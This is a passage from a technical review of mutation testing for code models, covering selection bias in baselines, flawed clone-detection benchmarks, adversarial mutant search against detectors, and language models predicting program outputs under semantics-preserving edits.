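The model fails on 170 of the 700 selected tasks, or 24%. Its accuracy appears to have fallen from 100% to 76%, although the mutations had no effect. The model had been lucky the first time on some of the 700 tasks and unlucky on some of the 300 that were discarded. It would solve 170 of the discarded tasks' mutants, so its accuracy on all 1,000 tasks would still be 70%. In general, if *p* is the probability of solving a task, the expected failure rate after selection is 1 − E[*p*²]/E[*p*], where E is the average over all tasks.

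Researchers can correct for this by rerunning the unmutated originals after selecting the tasks and using the new runs as the baseline. In this example, the model would again fail on about 24% of the originals, so the apparent effect would disappear. Aditi reports the share of right answers lost, which needs the same correction if a model's answers vary randomly between runs, because it also counts only tasks the model got right the first time.

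Mahmud and colleagues chose 54 tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved once. In new runs on the unmutated code, four models, including Opus, had an average success rate between 76% and 89%, depending on the scaffold and benchmark. Some of the failures came from the weaker models rather than from how the tasks were selected. Mutation lowered these averages by only 1.3 to 3.7 points, so assuming a 100% baseline would have greatly exaggerated its effect.

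Selection has misled researchers in image recognition too. When researchers built a new test set to replicate ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, existing models scored 11.7 points lower on it. The new photographs were meant to match the old ones in how often people agreed with the label. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) measured this agreement again and corrected for statistical bias in the matching, which left only about 3.6 points of the drop unexplained.

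### When mutation really does lower accuracy

If accuracy is still lower on the mutants after these checks, the model is sensitive to something in the text. It may be relying on a shortcut, but there are at least four other possible explanations.

**Unusual code.** A model may handle code like `if not not ready:` badly because it saw very little of it in training. In Aditi's experiment, both models lost the largest share of their right answers when the only change was redundant parentheses (22% for Qwen and 27% for DeepSeek). The parentheses left every name and operator in place, so a shortcut based on names probably doesn't explain the loss, but Aditi leaves the cause open.

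Comparing natural and unnatural versions of the same edit would help explain a drop in accuracy. *ReCode* can rename a variable to a plausible name suggested by a language model, a name like `VAR_0`, or a random mix of letters and digits. If accuracy falls only with the random names, the likely cause is their oddness. If it falls just as much with plausible new names, the model was probably relying on the original ones.

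A model's accuracy may drop on mutated programs because they are harder to follow, even though they do the same thing as the originals. Unrolling a loop, for example, leaves two copies of its body to trace. To test this explanation, a researcher can compare the model's results on the mutants with its results on unmutated programs of similar length and nesting. If the model fails equally often on both, difficulty is enough to explain the drop.

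Difficulty also matters for invariance in other tasks. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, gave nine models questions from six text datasets in 24 versions, with changes such as paraphrases and stray characters. They counted an answer as robust only if it was the same in all 24 versions. A model's accuracy on a dataset explained 92% of the variation in the share of robust answers. On film reviews, where accuracy was 95 to 97%, between 81% and 94% of answers were robust. Random errors at the same accuracy would have left only 33 to 54% robust, though that baseline assumes all questions are equally hard.

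A low invariance score may therefore mean only that a model is bad at the task, so comparing models with similar accuracy is fairer. Such models can still differ in robustness. On one reading-comprehension dataset, two models differed by one point in accuracy, but 78% of the larger model's answers were robust, compared with 56% of the smaller one's.

Names can contain information that the rest of the code does not, so renaming can remove it. A function that returns `amount * rate` probably calculates a charge, while one that returns `a * b` could be calculating an area. A model or a person asked to summarise the second function would have less information to use. In an experiment by Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2017), professional programmers found defects about 19% faster when names were whole words than when they were single letters or abbreviations.

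One precaution is to ask only questions whose answers the code fully determines, such as what `sum_even` returns for `[1, 2, 3, 4]`. Another is to compare an uninformative name with a misleading one. The right answer is 6 whether the function is named `sum_even`, `f17` or `sum_odd`. If the model makes more mistakes of all kinds with `f17`, it has lost a useful hint. If it answers 4 with `sum_odd`, it is following the name and ignoring the code. This is unusually direct evidence of a shortcut because relying on the name would produce that particular wrong answer, whereas unusual or difficult code would only make errors more common.

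The original program and its solution may have been in the model's training data, so the model can recall the solution when it sees the familiar text but not when it sees the mutant. This is also reliance on surface form, but it is specific to particular programs and is only weak evidence of how the model treats new ones.

If memorisation is the cause, mutation should lower accuracy most on the programs most familiar to the model. *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (2026) tests this by prompting each model ten times with every original bug and ten times with every mutant. It then checks whether the drop in accuracy is related to familiarity, which it estimates from how predictable the original code is to the model. Another test uses held-out tasks, which the model cannot have memorised. If mutation lowers accuracy on old tasks but not on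 equally hard held-out ones, memorisation is the likely cause.

These explanations can all be true at once, because replacing names with `id_000` makes code less familiar, removes hints and disguises memorised text. It can even help a model, as may have happened with DeepSeek. Aditi suggests that neutral names may remove misleading hints in some programs and useful ones in others, but the experiment did not test this.

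### Why an unchanged answer is not enough

A vulnerability detector that always answers "not vulnerable" is perfectly invariant, with a prediction change rate and an accuracy drop of 0% for every operator. Invariance is therefore useful evidence only if the model also changes its answer when the correct answer changes.

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) formally defines the two kinds of error for image classifiers. In this report's notation, *g*(*P*) is the right answer for *P*, and *P′* is an edited version of *P*.

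- The model is too sensitive if *g*(*P′*) = *g*(*P*) but *f*(*P′*) ≠ *f*(*P*).
- The model is too invariant if *g*(*P′*) ≠ *g*(*P*) but *f*(*P′*) = *f*(*P*).

To demonstrate the second error, they built a classifier that discards no information, which let them run it backwards. It turns a picture into 1,000 scores, one for each kind of object, and a large set of other numbers that play no part in the decision. They combined the scores from one picture with the other numbers from a second picture and ran the classifier backwards. The result looked like the second picture but had exactly the same scores as the first. They found the same weakness in an ordinary image classifier, using a different method. They argue that standard training is partly to blame, because it rewards a network for finding features that predict the label but doesn't reward it for using all the relevant ones.

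*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small, irrelevant changes were more likely than ordinary ones to miss relevant changes. Similarly, a code model trained only to keep its answer on meaning-preserving mutants could learn to keep it even when a mutation changes the program's meaning.

### Testing with both kinds of mutant

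The test also needs mutants that change the program's meaning. Each edit must change the correct answer to the question being asked, and some changes in behaviour don't. For example, the version of `sum_even` with `!=` still returns 4 for `[3, 1, 4]`, so a model asked about that list should still answer 4.

Meaning-preserving and meaning-changing edits should also look alike. If every meaning-preserving mutant has one new name and every meaning-changing mutant has ten new lines, a model could pass by reacting to the amount of new text. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for judging program equivalence, pairs correct rewrites with faulty ones. For example, the faulty version of the `if` rewrite negates the condition but does not swap the branches. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) likewise uses both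 kinds of edit, with 40 meaning-preserving and 20 meaning-changing transformations.

There are four possible outcomes for each program:

| Meaning-preserving mutant | Meaning-changing mutant | What the outcome supports |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | Different answer | The model responds to a relevant difference and ignores an irrelevant one |
| Same answer | Same answer | The model ignores the edited parts, or always gives the same answer |
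| Different answer | Different answer | The model reacts to any edit, or its answers are random |
| Different answer | Same answer | The model responds to surface form and misses the change in behaviour |

Suppose a model answers questions about `sum_even` from the function's name alone. It gives the same answer for a mutant that renames `total` and one that replaces `==` with `!=`, which is the outcome in the second row. Testing only the first mutant would have made the model look robust. Renaming the function might reveal the shortcut, but behaviour-preserving edits to the loop or the local variables would not, however many were made.

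The fourth outcome is the strongest evidence against a model, though a single case can be chance. A model that answers yes-or-no questions by coin toss produces each of the four outcomes a quarter of the time. Researchers should score the two mutants of a program together, because averaging the two pass rates doesn't distinguish the coin-tossing model from one that never changes its answer. Both average 50%, but the coin-tossing model passes both tests on 25% of programs, and the unchanging model passes both on none.

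Even the first outcome does not guarantee correct answers. Asked about `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, a model could answer 7 for the original and the renamed version of `sum_even`, and 5 for the version with `!=`. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) sets a stricter standard. It groups similar inputs, each with its own right answer, into a contrast set, and a model passes only if it answers all of them correctly. For the three versions of `sum_even`, the model would have to answer 6, 6 and 4. If a set had three yes-or-no questions, a model guessing at random would get them all right only one time in eight.

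### Would passing both tests show that a model grasps meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that text alone does not contain enough information for a model to learn meaning, which they define as the relation between a text and what its author intends to communicate. In one of their thought experiments, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub but never sees any program's inputs and outputs. It then has to work out what a new program returns. They consider this an unfair test, because nothing in the training data shows what the programs do.

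Bender and Koller also discuss the objection that a model might learn the meaning of Java from the unit tests in public code, which state the expected output for particular inputs. They accept this possibility but say that such a model would no longer be learning from form alone, because someone would have had to equip it to recognise and interpret the tests.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, studied the related question of whether a system could learn which expressions are equivalent from assertions in the text, such as a line stating that two expressions have the same value. They proved that it can if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. If the value depends on context, as with a variable in a program, the task can become impossible for any algorithm. The impossibility result concerns what a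 system can learn in general and does not rule out success on many particular programs.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models*, argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, which language models may capture, and that meaning does not require a link to things outside the text. If they are right, passing both mutation tests is relevant evidence, because the tests check whether a model treats related programs correctly.

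Part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". Bender and Koller's definition includes the author's intention, and mutation tests don't measure that. A programmer who meant to add up the odd numbers may write `sum_even` by mistake, but the program still adds up the even ones. If meaning is only what a program does, as in the term "program semantics", the tests are more relevant. The argument about learning from text alone also applies less directly to many recent code models, because their training includes the results of running code.

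Even under the narrower definition, passing both tests shows only reliable behaviour on the programs, questions and operators in the experiment. A model could have learned to recognise a few common rewrites without being able to work out what unfamiliar code does. Testing it with operators absent from its training data would help to distinguish these two abilities. Failing the tests is also limited evidence. Aditi declines to conclude from the lost assertions that the models do not understand hardware code, because the experiment did not identify why the models failed.

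## Experiments on clone detectors and small code classifiers

The first mutation tests of code models, from 2019 onwards, used small neural networks that each did one job, such as naming a method or judging whether two fragments are clones. Large language models have since surpassed these networks, so the scores are now mostly of historical interest. The experiments still matter because later ones follow the same procedure and several of the best-known results have more than one explanation.

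### Guessing a method's name

Rabin, Wang and Alipour (2019), in *Testing Neural Program Analyzers*, started with a few examples in the online demo of code2vec, which predicts a Java method's name from its body. One was a method that checks whether a number is prime. When the method used a `for` loop, code2vec correctly predicted the name `isPrime`. With an equivalent `while` loop, its top prediction was `skip`, and `isPrime` was not among its top five.

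*Evaluation of Generalizability of Neural Program Analyzers under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Rabin and Alipour, 2020) extended the test to seven transformations and about four million transformed methods. One transformation wraps part of the method in a block that catches every error. As Rabin and Alipour point out, this changes how the program handles errors, so it does not preserve behaviour on every input. The later study by Rabin and colleagues, which measured the prediction change rate, dropped this transformation and kept the other six.

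In that study, Rabin and colleagues compared code2vec with two other networks. One, code2seq, reads paths through the syntax tree one node at a time and writes the name word by word. The other, GGNN, works on the syntax tree with added links for how data and control pass between parts of the method. They trained each network on three collections of Java code, ranging from 11 to 9,500 projects, then made 2.8 million mutants, each with one transformation in one place. The table gives the share of predictions that changed, averaged over the mutants from all three collections.

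| Transformation | code2vec | code2seq | GGNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two independent statements | 65.4% | 43.3% | 29.0% |
| Exchange `for` and `while` loops | 52.3% | 44.0% | 33.2% |
| Flip a true/false variable and adjust its uses | 49.2% | 49.0% | 32.5% |
| Rename a variable | 44.9% | 48.5% | 33.4% |
| Replace `switch` with `if` | 38.4% | 32.8% | 44.8% |
| Add an unused variable | 33.8% | 39.2% | 38.5% |

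For individual models, the rate ranged from 26% for GGNN to 73% for code2vec, both from swapping independent statements. GGNN's rate was plausibly low because the swap doesn't change its links between dependent statements.

Most of these changes replaced one wrong name with another. When Rabin and colleagues renamed variables in the largest collection, 31.9% of GGNN's predictions changed, and 30.0% of all its predictions changed from one wrong name to another. The share of exactly right names rose slightly, from 15.3% to 15.7%. Across all the experiments, the transformations made 23% of code2vec's correct predictions wrong, compared with 20% of code2seq's and fewer than 5% of GGNN's. The range of 26% to 73% therefore mainly reflects the networks' instability on methods they already named incorrectly.

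F1 scores in the same study are much lower after renaming, but the comparison is unfair because the two sets contain different mixes of methods. Precision (*P*) is the share of predicted words that belong in the name, and recall (*R*) is the share of the name's words that the network predicted. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the right name is `computeResult`, the answer `compute` has 100% precision and 50% recall, which gives an F1 of 67%. On the largest collection, GGNN scored 55% on the ordinary test methods and 25% on the renamed ones. A method with ten variables produces ten renamed mutants and a method with no variables produces none, so longer methods count for much more in the second score. When the same methods were compared before and after renaming, GGNN's share of exactly right names did not fall. Much of the apparent loss therefore probably comes from the different mix of methods,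 although partly right names may also have got worse.

Another weakness of method naming as a test of whether a model relies on meaning is that the right answer is partly a matter of surface form. Programmers choose method names, and a method that adds up even numbers could just as well be called `sumEven`, `evenTotal` or `addEvens`. Local variable names are evidence of that choice. Java programmers often use the name `other` for the argument of `compareTo`, so a network that changes its prediction when `other` becomes `var0` has lost real information about the label. Swapping two independent statements removes much less such information, so code2vec's 65% on that transformation is better evidence of reliance on surface form than its 45% on renaming.

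More training data helped some of the networks. The rate at which renaming changed code2vec's predictions fell from 55% with its smallest training set to 42% with its largest, while GGNN's rate did not improve. Predictions from code2vec and code2seq tended to change more often for longer methods and for edits in several places at once, but neither factor made much difference to GGNN.

### What BigCloneBench labels as a clone

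Clone detection could be a better test if the training labels recorded whether two fragments do the same job, since that doesn't depend on the names in the code. But a detector learns to predict its training labels, and those in BigCloneBench, the most widely used collection, don't record this.

According to Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul, BigCloneBench's makers chose 43 common tasks, such as copying a file, and searched 2.5 million Java files for methods that might perform one of them. Human judges then decided whether each method performed the task, even if it also did other things. The benchmark counts any two methods that perform the same task as a clone pair. About 15,000 methods produced 8.9 million clone pairs this way, and no one checked the pairs themselves. For example, BigCloneBench labels a three-line method that only copies a file as a clone of a 762-line method in which copying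 a file is a small part of the work.

Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul checked 406 pairs from the category with the least textual similarity, which contains 95% of the clone pairs and is the one that matters for type 4 clones. They concluded that in 93% of the pairs, the two pieces of code did not do the same job. They had initially disagreed with each other on 42 pairs, while OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with their final verdicts on only 12. They also reviewed 179 papers that used the benchmark and found 139 whose results on semantic clones depend on these labels.

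The 93% figure depends on how a clone is defined. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul asked whether two methods have the same main purpose, whereas the benchmark's makers asked only whether both contain code for a given task. Many of the disputed labels may be correct under the makers' definition. The makers built the benchmark to measure how many textual clones a detector finds, and Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul accept it for that purpose.

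Chanchal Roy, one of the makers of BigCloneBench, has since joined in the criticism. In *On the Use of Deep Learning Models for Semantic Clone Detection*, Pinku, Mondal and Roy (2024) warn that testing semantic clone detectors on BigCloneBench may give misleading results, and that the benchmark may not suit machine learning at all. So little about the benchmark itself remains in dispute, but it is harder to decide what to make of the models that researchers have already trained on it.

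A detector can score well on these labels by using shortcuts, even on unmutated programs. The benchmark contains only 288,367 pairs labelled as non-clones, so a detector that always answers "clone" would have a precision of 97% and a recall of 100%. Many researchers therefore add non-clones by pairing methods from different tasks, but some of these pairs are mislabelled. For example, a method that copies a directory usually copies files too.

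The added pairs also let a detector succeed by recognising the topic. It can label many pairs correctly because both methods mention files, or both mention web addresses, without identifying what either method does. Copying files alone accounts for over half of the clone pairs. Topic recognition would explain why the linear model of Yu and colleagues did so well using only identifier names. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul report that when Yu and colleagues replaced the names with abstract ones, the F1 scores of three neural detectors fell by 16% to 27%. A drop would be expected if the detectors relied on names, but the result depends on the same doubtful labels.

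### Fifteen clone operators and five detectors

Pinku and colleagues tested five detectors with the 15 operators that Svajlenko and Roy had used to plant clones:

- **ASTNN** splits the syntax tree into one small tree per statement and reads them in order.
- **GMN** compares two syntax trees with added links for data and control flow.
- **CodeBERT** is an early language model for code, with 125 million parameters (adjustable numbers).
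- **CLCDSA** compares nine hand-designed measurements of each fragment.
- **C4** builds on CodeBERT, with extra training that pulls clones together and pushes other pairs apart.

The first three were trained on BigCloneBench. CLCDSA and C4 were trained on solutions to programming contests, where the two programs in a clone pair can be in different languages. For testing, Pinku and colleagues used SemanticCloneBench, which pairs Java answers to the same Stack Overflow question. They shuffled the answers to make non-clone pairs, so the test set had 997 clone pairs and 993 non-clone pairs.

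Changing the dataset, without any mutation, reduced performance more than any of the mutation operators did. ASTNN's F1 score fell from 0.94 on BigCloneBench to 0.49 on SemanticCloneBench, CodeBERT's from 0.94 to 0.56, and GMN's from 0.95 to 0.68. The next table shows the results after Pinku and colleagues mutated SemanticCloneBench.

| Edit | ASTNN | GMN | CodeBERT | CLCDSA | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
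| None | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Layout or comments (six operators) | 0.49 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.23 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Rename an identifier everywhere | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Rename one occurrence | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.66 |
| Change a number | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Change a string | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Add a parameter | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
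| Delete a parameter | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Insert a line | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| Delete a line | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Put a line inside an `if` | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.65 |

C4's score hardly changes, and Pinku and colleagues call it the most robust of the five. They conclude that the models learn the inherent semantics of code. They also conclude from the stable scores that the mutations do not change behaviour much.

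The operators contradict the second conclusion, because eight of the 15 generally do change behaviour, and a method with a line missing usually no longer works. The first conclusion does not follow either. C4 scores 0.66 when the mutation deletes a line and 0.65 to 0.66 when it only adds a comment or a space. A model that judged behaviour should respond differently to these edits, whereas one that ignores all small edits would produce similar scores for both. The mutated pairs also keep their original labels, which is reasonable if "clone" includes near copies but penalises a detector that correctly identifies a broken method.

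The scores are also low in absolute terms. About half of the pairs are clones, so a detector that labels every pair a clone gets an F1 score of 0.67. GMN scores 0.68 without mutation because it labels about 85% of pairs as clones. Judging by the precision and recall that Pinku and colleagues report, none of the five detectors classified more than about 63% of the unmutated pairs correctly. With accuracy this low, a stable score under mutation is weak evidence that a detector understands code.

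F1 can also obscure changes in precision and recall. When the operator changes a string, C4's recall rises from 0.71 to 0.90 and its precision falls from 0.61 to 0.55, but its F1 rises by only 0.02. Pinku and colleagues do not report the prediction change rate, which would have shown how many individual verdicts changed.

C4's stability has been credited to its training across languages. But the CLCDSA detector was also trained across languages, and its score fell from 0.23 to 0.15 when a number changed. C4 also differs from CodeBERT in both training data and training method, so comparing them does not show which of the two accounts for C4's stability.

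The drop in GMN's score from 0.68 to 0.56 when a mutation adds a parameter is easier to interpret. Its recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56 while its precision barely changed, so it missed many clone pairs it had detected before the mutation. A new parameter changes how other code must call a method, so some of those pairs are arguably no longer clones under a strict definition of equal behaviour.

The rises are more surprising, such as when inserting a line raises ASTNN's F1 from 0.49 to 0.73, with precision rising from 0.66 to 0.82 and recall from 0.39 to 0.66. The operator inserts the line whether or not a pair is a clone, so the line should not help a detector find the right answer. Pinku and colleagues suggest that some mutations may have a normalising effect, but they do not test this.

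Another possibility is that the sample changed. An operator that changes numbers needs a fragment with a number in it, and one that changes strings needs a string. If the mutated datasets leave out fragments that the operator can't change, they contain a different and perhaps easier mix of pairs. The big rises for ASTNN and CodeBERT occur only with the three operators that change a number, change a string or insert a line. CLCDSA's precision falls from 0.41 to between 0.32 and 0.34 with the same three operators and stays at 0.40 or above with the others. Such different detectors are unlikely to react to the same three edits by chance, so the datasets themselves may well differ.

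A lack of suitable places does not easily account for the largest rise, though, because almost any method has room for another line. It also doesn't explain why C4's score stayed flat for two of the three operators. Pinku and colleagues do not say how many pairs each mutated dataset contains. Scoring the detectors on the unmutated versions of the same pairs would settle the question, because a rise already present there cannot come from the mutation.

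### Searching for the mutant that fools the model

The experiments described so far applied each edit without considering how the model would respond. A search instead tries many mutants and keeps those most likely to fool the model. Rabin and colleagues mention an early example by Yefet and colleagues (2020), who generated misleading programs using attribution, a way of estimating which parts of an input influenced a prediction. Henkel and colleagues (2022) ran a similar search on models that summarise programs, using edits such as renaming and loop unrolling.

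Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations*, compared mutations chosen at random with mutations chosen by search. They used OJClone, a collection of 52,000 C programs that solve 104 programming problems, and wrote 15 mutation operators. Each operator can apply in many places. One short program had 45 such places, and because each edit can be made or not, it had 2⁴⁵ possible combinations, or about 35 trillion.

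They chose combinations of edits in four ways. Random choice applies each edit with probability one half. A genetic algorithm repeatedly combines and alters candidates to make the text as different as possible from the original. A third method looks for code that a simple statistical model predicts poorly. The fourth trains a neural network to choose edits, rewarding it when a detector called TextLSTM no longer classifies the mutant as a clone. Random choice took less than an hour for the whole collection, and the trained network took a week.

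The table gives F1 scores for TextLSTM, which reads code as plain text, and for two detectors that use syntax trees.

| Test pairs | TextLSTM | ASTNN | TBCCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmutated programs | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Random edits | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Search for different text | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Search for unpredictable code | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Search trained against TextLSTM | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.86 |

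The trained search did the most damage to TextLSTM, as expected, and also carried over to ASTNN. Against TBCCD, the search for different text worked much better, though it takes less computation. A "worst case" found with one detector may therefore not be the worst for another.

The first row of the table shows that the detectors matched two solutions by different people almost perfectly. They did much worse at matching an original with its own altered copy, although the copy uses the same method of solution. Memorisation may be part of the reason, because Zhang and colleagues made the test mutants from the same collection of originals they had used to train the detectors.

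Unusual code is another likely cause. Zhang and colleagues divided their operators into two groups and applied each group wherever possible. The first group had three operators, which split numbers into sums, add dead code, and delete comments and some print statements. It lowered the average F1 score of the three detectors to 0.74. The second group had 12 operators, including renaming and loop changes, and lowered the score only to 0.88. If the detectors had relied mainly on names, the group that included renaming would probably have lowered the score more.

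Some of the mutants may also have changed behaviour. Zhang and colleagues describe all 15 operators as preserving it, but one deletes print statements with fixed text on the assumption that they are debugging messages. In a contest program that answers `YES` or `NO`, the fixed text is the answer. In one of their example programs, the number 10 becomes `(5 + 2.5 + 2.5)`. That is harmless there, because C stores the result as a whole number, but the same trick can go wrong in a division:

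```c
7 / 2                  // 3
7 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5)    // 3.5
```

Zhang and colleagues also tried four older detectors that do not use machine learning, and these found at most 11% of the altered clones. Low recall alone does not show that the mutation caused the failure. In an earlier study, one of the four, Deckard, found only 5% of the clones in the original collection, though those clones were pairs of solutions written by different people.

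*Auto-SPT* (2025) updated the search with newer detectors and 20 new transformations for Python programs, which Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed and implemented. The search starts with one program and runs for ten rounds. Each round applies every transformation to the five best mutants so far and discards results that fail the program's unit tests. It then keeps the five that the detector rates as furthest from the original, on a scale from 0 for a clone to 1 for a non-clone.

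The table shows the average distance for the mutant the search finally selected. The first column uses four rewrites from *ReCode*: renaming, changing conditions, exchanging loops and swapping `if` branches. The second uses new implementations of the same four, and the third uses five implementations of each.

| Detector | *ReCode*'s four rewrites | Same four, new code | Same four, five versions each | 20 new rewrites |
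|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.93 |

The last two columns are the most informative to compare because the search had 20 options per round in both. The new kinds of rewrite had a far larger effect than extra versions of the old ones. EmbeddingGemma and Snowflake's model are recent general-purpose models that turn text into lists of numbers for comparison, so the weakness extends beyond the small networks of 2019. The experiment also avoids one flaw of OJClone, because the test programs solve problems that did not appear in training.

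Like other worst-case results, these are weak evidence of how often a detector fails. With 20 rewrites, the search examines up to 920 mutants of each program (20 in the first round and 100 in each of the other nine). Even a detector that wrongly rejected only one mutant in 200, independently each time, would have a 99% chance of failing at least once. One such mutant is enough for someone trying to hide copied code, but a developer looking for clones after ordinary refactoring needs to know the average failure rate. Random mutation is the way to estimate that rate.

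The unit tests can also miss changes in behaviour, and an accurate detector should rate mutants with such changes as far from the original. Since the search keeps the most distant mutants, it may tend to select those whose behaviour was changed by a faulty transformation. Running the selected mutants on many new inputs would show how common this is.

The new rewrites are also unlike most changes that programmers make. Examples include "Circular Buffer State Threading with Modular Iteration" and "Cyclic Variable Rotation with Lambda Chaining", the second of which worked on only 11 of 1,000 programs. *ReCode*'s rewrites better represent everyday changes. For these, the average distance stayed between 0.07 and 0.29, even though the search had picked the mutants that looked least like clones. CodeBERT's average of 0.24 had a standard deviation of 0.40, which suggests that it still classified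 most of the mutants as clones and confidently classified a minority as non-clones.

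## Experiments on language models reading single programs

A language model, unlike a clone detector, can predict what a program returns for a given input. Researchers can find the correct answer by running the program, so they don't need doubtful labels like those in BigCloneBench. They have tested models on this task before and after mutation, and have also asked them to find planted bugs and describe a program's purpose. The reported losses in performance range from almost nothing to 78%, and much of this variation comes from differences in how the studies counted them.

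### Predicting what a mutated program returns

In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) used two collections of short Python functions. LiveCodeBench contains human solutions to programming contest problems, and CRUXEval contains 800 functions written by the language model CodeLlama. The 2026 version of their study covers nine models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3, both released in late 2025.

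They made five kinds of mutant. Renaming replaces a name with a random string such as `eAJMfVcq`. Mirroring turns `n % 2 == 0` into `0 == n % 2`. The other three swap the branches of an `if` statement, convert `for` loops to `while` loops, and unroll the last one or two rounds of a loop. Converting and then unrolling the loop in `sum_even` gives:

```python
def sum_even(numbers):
    total = 0
    i = 0
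    while i < len(numbers) - 1:
        n = numbers[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
        i += 1
    if i < len(numbers):
        n = numbers[i]
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench programs for which three of the models predicted the right output.

| Mutation | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-3 | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
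| None | 97.1 | 100.0 | 62.6 |
| Rename variables | 98.5 | 68.1 | 76.6 |
| Mirror comparisons | 81.0 | 76.0 | 58.5 |
| Swap `if` branches | 78.3 | 71.4 | 50.7 |
| Convert `for` to `while` | 72.4 | 55.3 | 49.1 |
| Unroll loops | 29.0 | 29.6 | 18.4 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska take drops of up to 70 points as evidence that the models lack a true understanding of what programs do. But the largest drops are probably an artefact of counting. The scores are shares of distinct programs, and a program without a suitable loop has no unrolled version to solve. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska do not report how many programs each mutation could change. The 2025 version of their paper offers a clue, because it gives very different scores for the same models and the same mutation on LiveCodeBench:

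| Model | No mutation (2025) | Unrolled (2025) | Unrolled (2026) | 2026 score ÷ 2025 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.0 | 60.0 | 18.4 | 0.31 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 48.0 | 15.2 | 0.32 |
| Mistral | 32.0 | 33.0 | 10.4 | 0.32 |

The ratio is nearly the same for all three models. The simplest explanation is that the 2025 version reports scores as a share of the unrolled programs, while the 2026 version reports them as a share of all programs, of which a little under a third could be unrolled. If so, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 solved over 90% of the unrolled programs.

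Renaming, by contrast, applies to almost any program and produces up to two versions of each. A model seems to get credit for solving either version, which would explain why eight of the nine models scored higher on CRUXEval after renaming. Giving models two attempts at each original program would be a fairer baseline.

Comparing models on the same mutants avoids both problems. GPT-5.2 solved 72.4% of the programs after loop conversion, so at least that many had a loop to convert. Gemini-3 solved only 55.3%, so it failed on at least 17% of the benchmark, although it had solved every original program. The gap between the two models is 30 points after renaming, which is the study's best evidence that a model depends on names, though using random strings as names also makes the code unusual.

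The structural mutations are weaker evidence about shortcuts. Loop conversion and unrolling give the model an extra counter to track, so even a model that works through the code step by step would be expected to do somewhat worse. Mirroring a comparison makes the program no harder to follow, so a drop there would suggest that the model has trouble with unfamiliar forms. But it is impossible to tell how much of GPT-5.2's fall to 81.0% is real without knowing how many programs contain a comparison to mirror.

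### Correct answers with faulty explanations

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also had experts read the models' explanations for LiveCodeBench programs. Flawed reasoning accompanied 10% to 50% of the correct answers from models trained for code, and up to 55% of those from Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model. The explanations from GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3 were consistently sound.

Some of the published examples cast doubt on these labels. In one, a function checks whether a string consists of the first letters of a list of words. The words are "an" and "apple", whose first letters spell "aa", and the string is "a", so the answer is `False`. GraniteCode answered `True`. When told that this was wrong, it switched to `False` but explained that the first letters spell "an". Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present this as sound reasoning, along with a reply from Llama 3.2 that gives the correct total of seven points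 but lists only six.

The GraniteCode example also shows a weakness of the feedback procedure, which let most models try again up to five times. When a question has only two possible answers, telling a model that its first answer is wrong reveals the correct one.

A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. But a correct answer with a wrong explanation is a warning that the model may fail on a similar program, and mutating the original program is one way to check.

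### Another study reverses the ranking

Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026), in *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, tested 14 models on CRUXEval, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They renamed variables to common names taken at random from popular Python projects, so the new names were familiar but irrelevant. Separately, they applied structural edits such as swapping operands, converting loops and adding dead code. Their results for renaming are almost the reverse of Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's:

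| CRUXEval accuracy | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, original | 86.0% | 76.8% |
| Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, renamed | 87.0% | 66.2% |
| Spiess and colleagues, original | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Spiess and colleagues, renamed | about 76.4% | 98.4% |

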